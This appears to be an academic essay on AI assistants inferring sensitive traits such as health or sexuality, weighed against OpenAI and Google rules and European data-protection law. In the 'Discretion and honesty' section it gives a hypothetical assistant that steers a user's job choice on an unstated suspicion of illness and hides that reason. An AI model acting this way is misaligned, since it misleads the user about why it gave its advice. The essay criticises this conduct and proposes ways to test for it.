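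OpenAI's rules could support either granting or refusing the manager's request to infer a diagnosis from emails. The assistant should generally agree to analyse or classify text that a user supplies, even if it contains sensitive information, and should assume that the user has the right to supply it. For example, it should convert an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the content. That argument does not cover inference, because the manager has the emails but not the diagnosis. OpenAI also limits the assistant to material drawn from the user's own text, which would support a refusal. A rule that mentioned inferred traits would resolve the conflict.

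The candidate rule should cover any particular person whom the user can identify, not only a named one. The manager could replace the employee's name with "Employee A" and still know whom the answer concerns.

A strict version would also do harm. Suppose a daughter writes that her father has twice got lost on his way home and asks whether he might have dementia. Her question concerns a private person's health, but refusing to answer would protect nobody, because she saw the lapses herself and is trying to get him help. The assistant can respond as OpenAI recommends for the dizzy user, by explaining what can cause such lapses, including treatable conditions, and suggesting a doctor. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity supports treating her differently from an employer, because a relative who cares for someone is a proper recipient of such information and an employer usually is not.

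The manager might get round the rule by asking how illness generally shows in emails. No rule can prevent this without blocking ordinary medical information, but he would then have to judge the employee himself. Rules about sexuality can be stricter than rules about health, because it is hard to think of a caring purpose that requires guessing whether a neighbour is gay.

A journalist who studies a politician has a stronger claim to an answer. If she asks how a member of parliament will vote on a bill, the assistant can estimate this from earlier votes and speeches. These are public acts in a public role, and Article 9 makes an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. There is no comparable justification for guessing the politician's sexuality. Health is an intermediate case, because voters have an interest in whether a head of government can do the job. The assistant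 could collect documented facts, such as missed meetings and official medical statements, without inferring an illness from the way the politician speaks. The journalist would lose little, since a careful newspaper would not print a model's guess as evidence.

The model cannot check whether a user is a journalist, so the rule has to depend on who the subject is and which trait is at issue. A politician's teenage son, for example, remains a private person no matter who asks about him. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when users ask for political arguments tailored to themselves. If the assistant agreed, anyone could get such arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

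Rules of this kind require a model to judge who may properly learn what. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which models did this badly by default, and better when they had to reason explicitly about the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. A rule that spells out these elements is therefore likely to achieve more than a short instruction to respect privacy.

### Discretion and honesty

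Suppose the woman has two job offers and asks which to accept. The assistant has inferred from earlier messages that she is probably ill, so it recommends the less demanding job but gives only the shorter commute as its reason. It has followed the rule against volunteering a sensitive trait, but it has misled her. If she is healthy and takes the advice, she loses the better job because of an assumption she had no chance to correct.

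OpenAI counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. It also wants the assistant to be open about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and an inferred illness is likely to be both. Read strictly, OpenAI's honesty rule favours telling the user about the inference, while Google's rule on sensitive assumptions favours saying nothing.

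The two can be reconciled if the assistant may stay silent only about suspicions that do not affect its answer. If a suspicion would affect the answer, the assistant should either set it aside or disclose that it played a part. In the example, it could ask whether health or family commitments limit the hours she can work, and then use her answer. OpenAI has a comparable rule for instructions that users cannot see. If a business customer has told the assistant to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should say that it cannot answer in miles before it gives the figure in kilometres. Changing the unit without comment would mislead the user.

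A model's silence about what it infers is harder to excuse as tact than the silence of a doctor who orders a blood test without naming the disease she fears. Her patient knows that she is assessing his health and can ask what the test is for, but a user who wants career advice does not expect a medical assessment and has no reason to ask about one.

The more serious difficulty is that a model may be unable to ignore its inferences, since Holmov and colleagues found that a model's answers can depend on its internal estimate of the user. Training a model not to mention traits could therefore leave it using its inferences without disclosing them, which would be worse for users than mentioning them too freely.

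Providers can test for this by asking the model about the job offers a hundred times with the woman's earlier messages and a hundred times without them. If it recommended the quieter job 80 times with the messages and 50 times without them, the messages would be influencing its advice, and a rule of silence would be hiding that influence.

### Whether the right belongs in a conversation

Critics could argue that these rules apply a right against the state to something closer to a chat between acquaintances. The Census judgment concerned officials who could compel answers. A friend who guesses that someone is pregnant because she declines wine has not violated her rights, and conversation would be worse if listeners drew no conclusions.

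The argument supports letting users waive most of these rules. It is weaker against the rules themselves, because they let the assistant infer whatever it needs to understand a request and restrict what happens to a sensitive conclusion afterwards. Unlike a friend, an assistant may also keep searchable notes on millions of people and belong to a company that sells advertising. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2019 remarks on profiling by private companies lend support to such rules, and Article 9 binds companies directly. When a public authority uses an assistant, for instance to handle welfare claims, the original right applies in full, and a claimant's agreement counts for less because she depends on the benefit.

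Refusals may also harm users more than they protect people. OpenAI treats some privacy refusals as failures, such as declining to list estate agents because they are private individuals. Discretion reduced helpfulness only slightly in Huang and colleagues' test, but they scored only needs that the user's notes stated explicitly. If a user with high blood pressure would have liked a low-salt dinner but the notes did not ask for one, the score would not change when the assistant failed to suggest it. Discretion therefore probably reduces helpfulness somewhat more than the test shows, though still only a little when the assistant asks a question instead of refusing.

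### What only the provider can do

A model can choose its words, ask questions and decline to guess. It cannot control where a conversation goes after the reply.

| Rule | What the model can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clues with their requests | Ask instead of combining clues | Decide which earlier conversations reach the model |
| Do not volunteer a trait | Put warnings in conditional form | Test whether unmentioned traits still change the answers |
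| Do not save without asking | Leave inferred traits out of its notes | Set defaults, notify users and delete every copy |
| Do not let a trait show to others | Leave out details the recipient does not need | Filter memories and screen messages before they go out |
| Disclose and correct | List visible notes and accept corrections | Check the user's identity and search stored logs |
| Do not guess about third parties | Decline and offer other help | Notice accounts that profile many people |

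If a manager submitted the emails of 400 employees one employee at a time, the model might see each request alone. OpenAI acknowledges that the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse, and says the company may monitor accounts for unusual activity.

The provider may also infer traits outside the model's replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was using a router, a program that decides which model answers, to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to particular models. The aim is good, but the router has to assess the user's mental state. Rules about what the assistant says would not limit that assessment or affect advertising systems that read the same conversations. A provider whose model followed all six rules could still breach Article 9 if it lacked users' explicit consent to process data that reveal their health.

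Users also need a way to waive a rule without letting anyone else waive it for them. OpenAI ranks business customers' instructions above users', so a business customer can switch off any default that a user can. An employer that offered its staff an assistant built on OpenAI's models could remove a default against volunteering or saving sensitive traits. Putting these rules at the root level would stop the employer, but would also stop a user who wanted a profile of herself. OpenAI could instead put them at the system level, which business customers cannot override, and link them to a setting that only the user controls. Anthropic already divides control over Claude's memory in a similar way. It says that on its plans for organisations, administrators decide whether memory is available, but it stays off for each employee until that employee turns it on.
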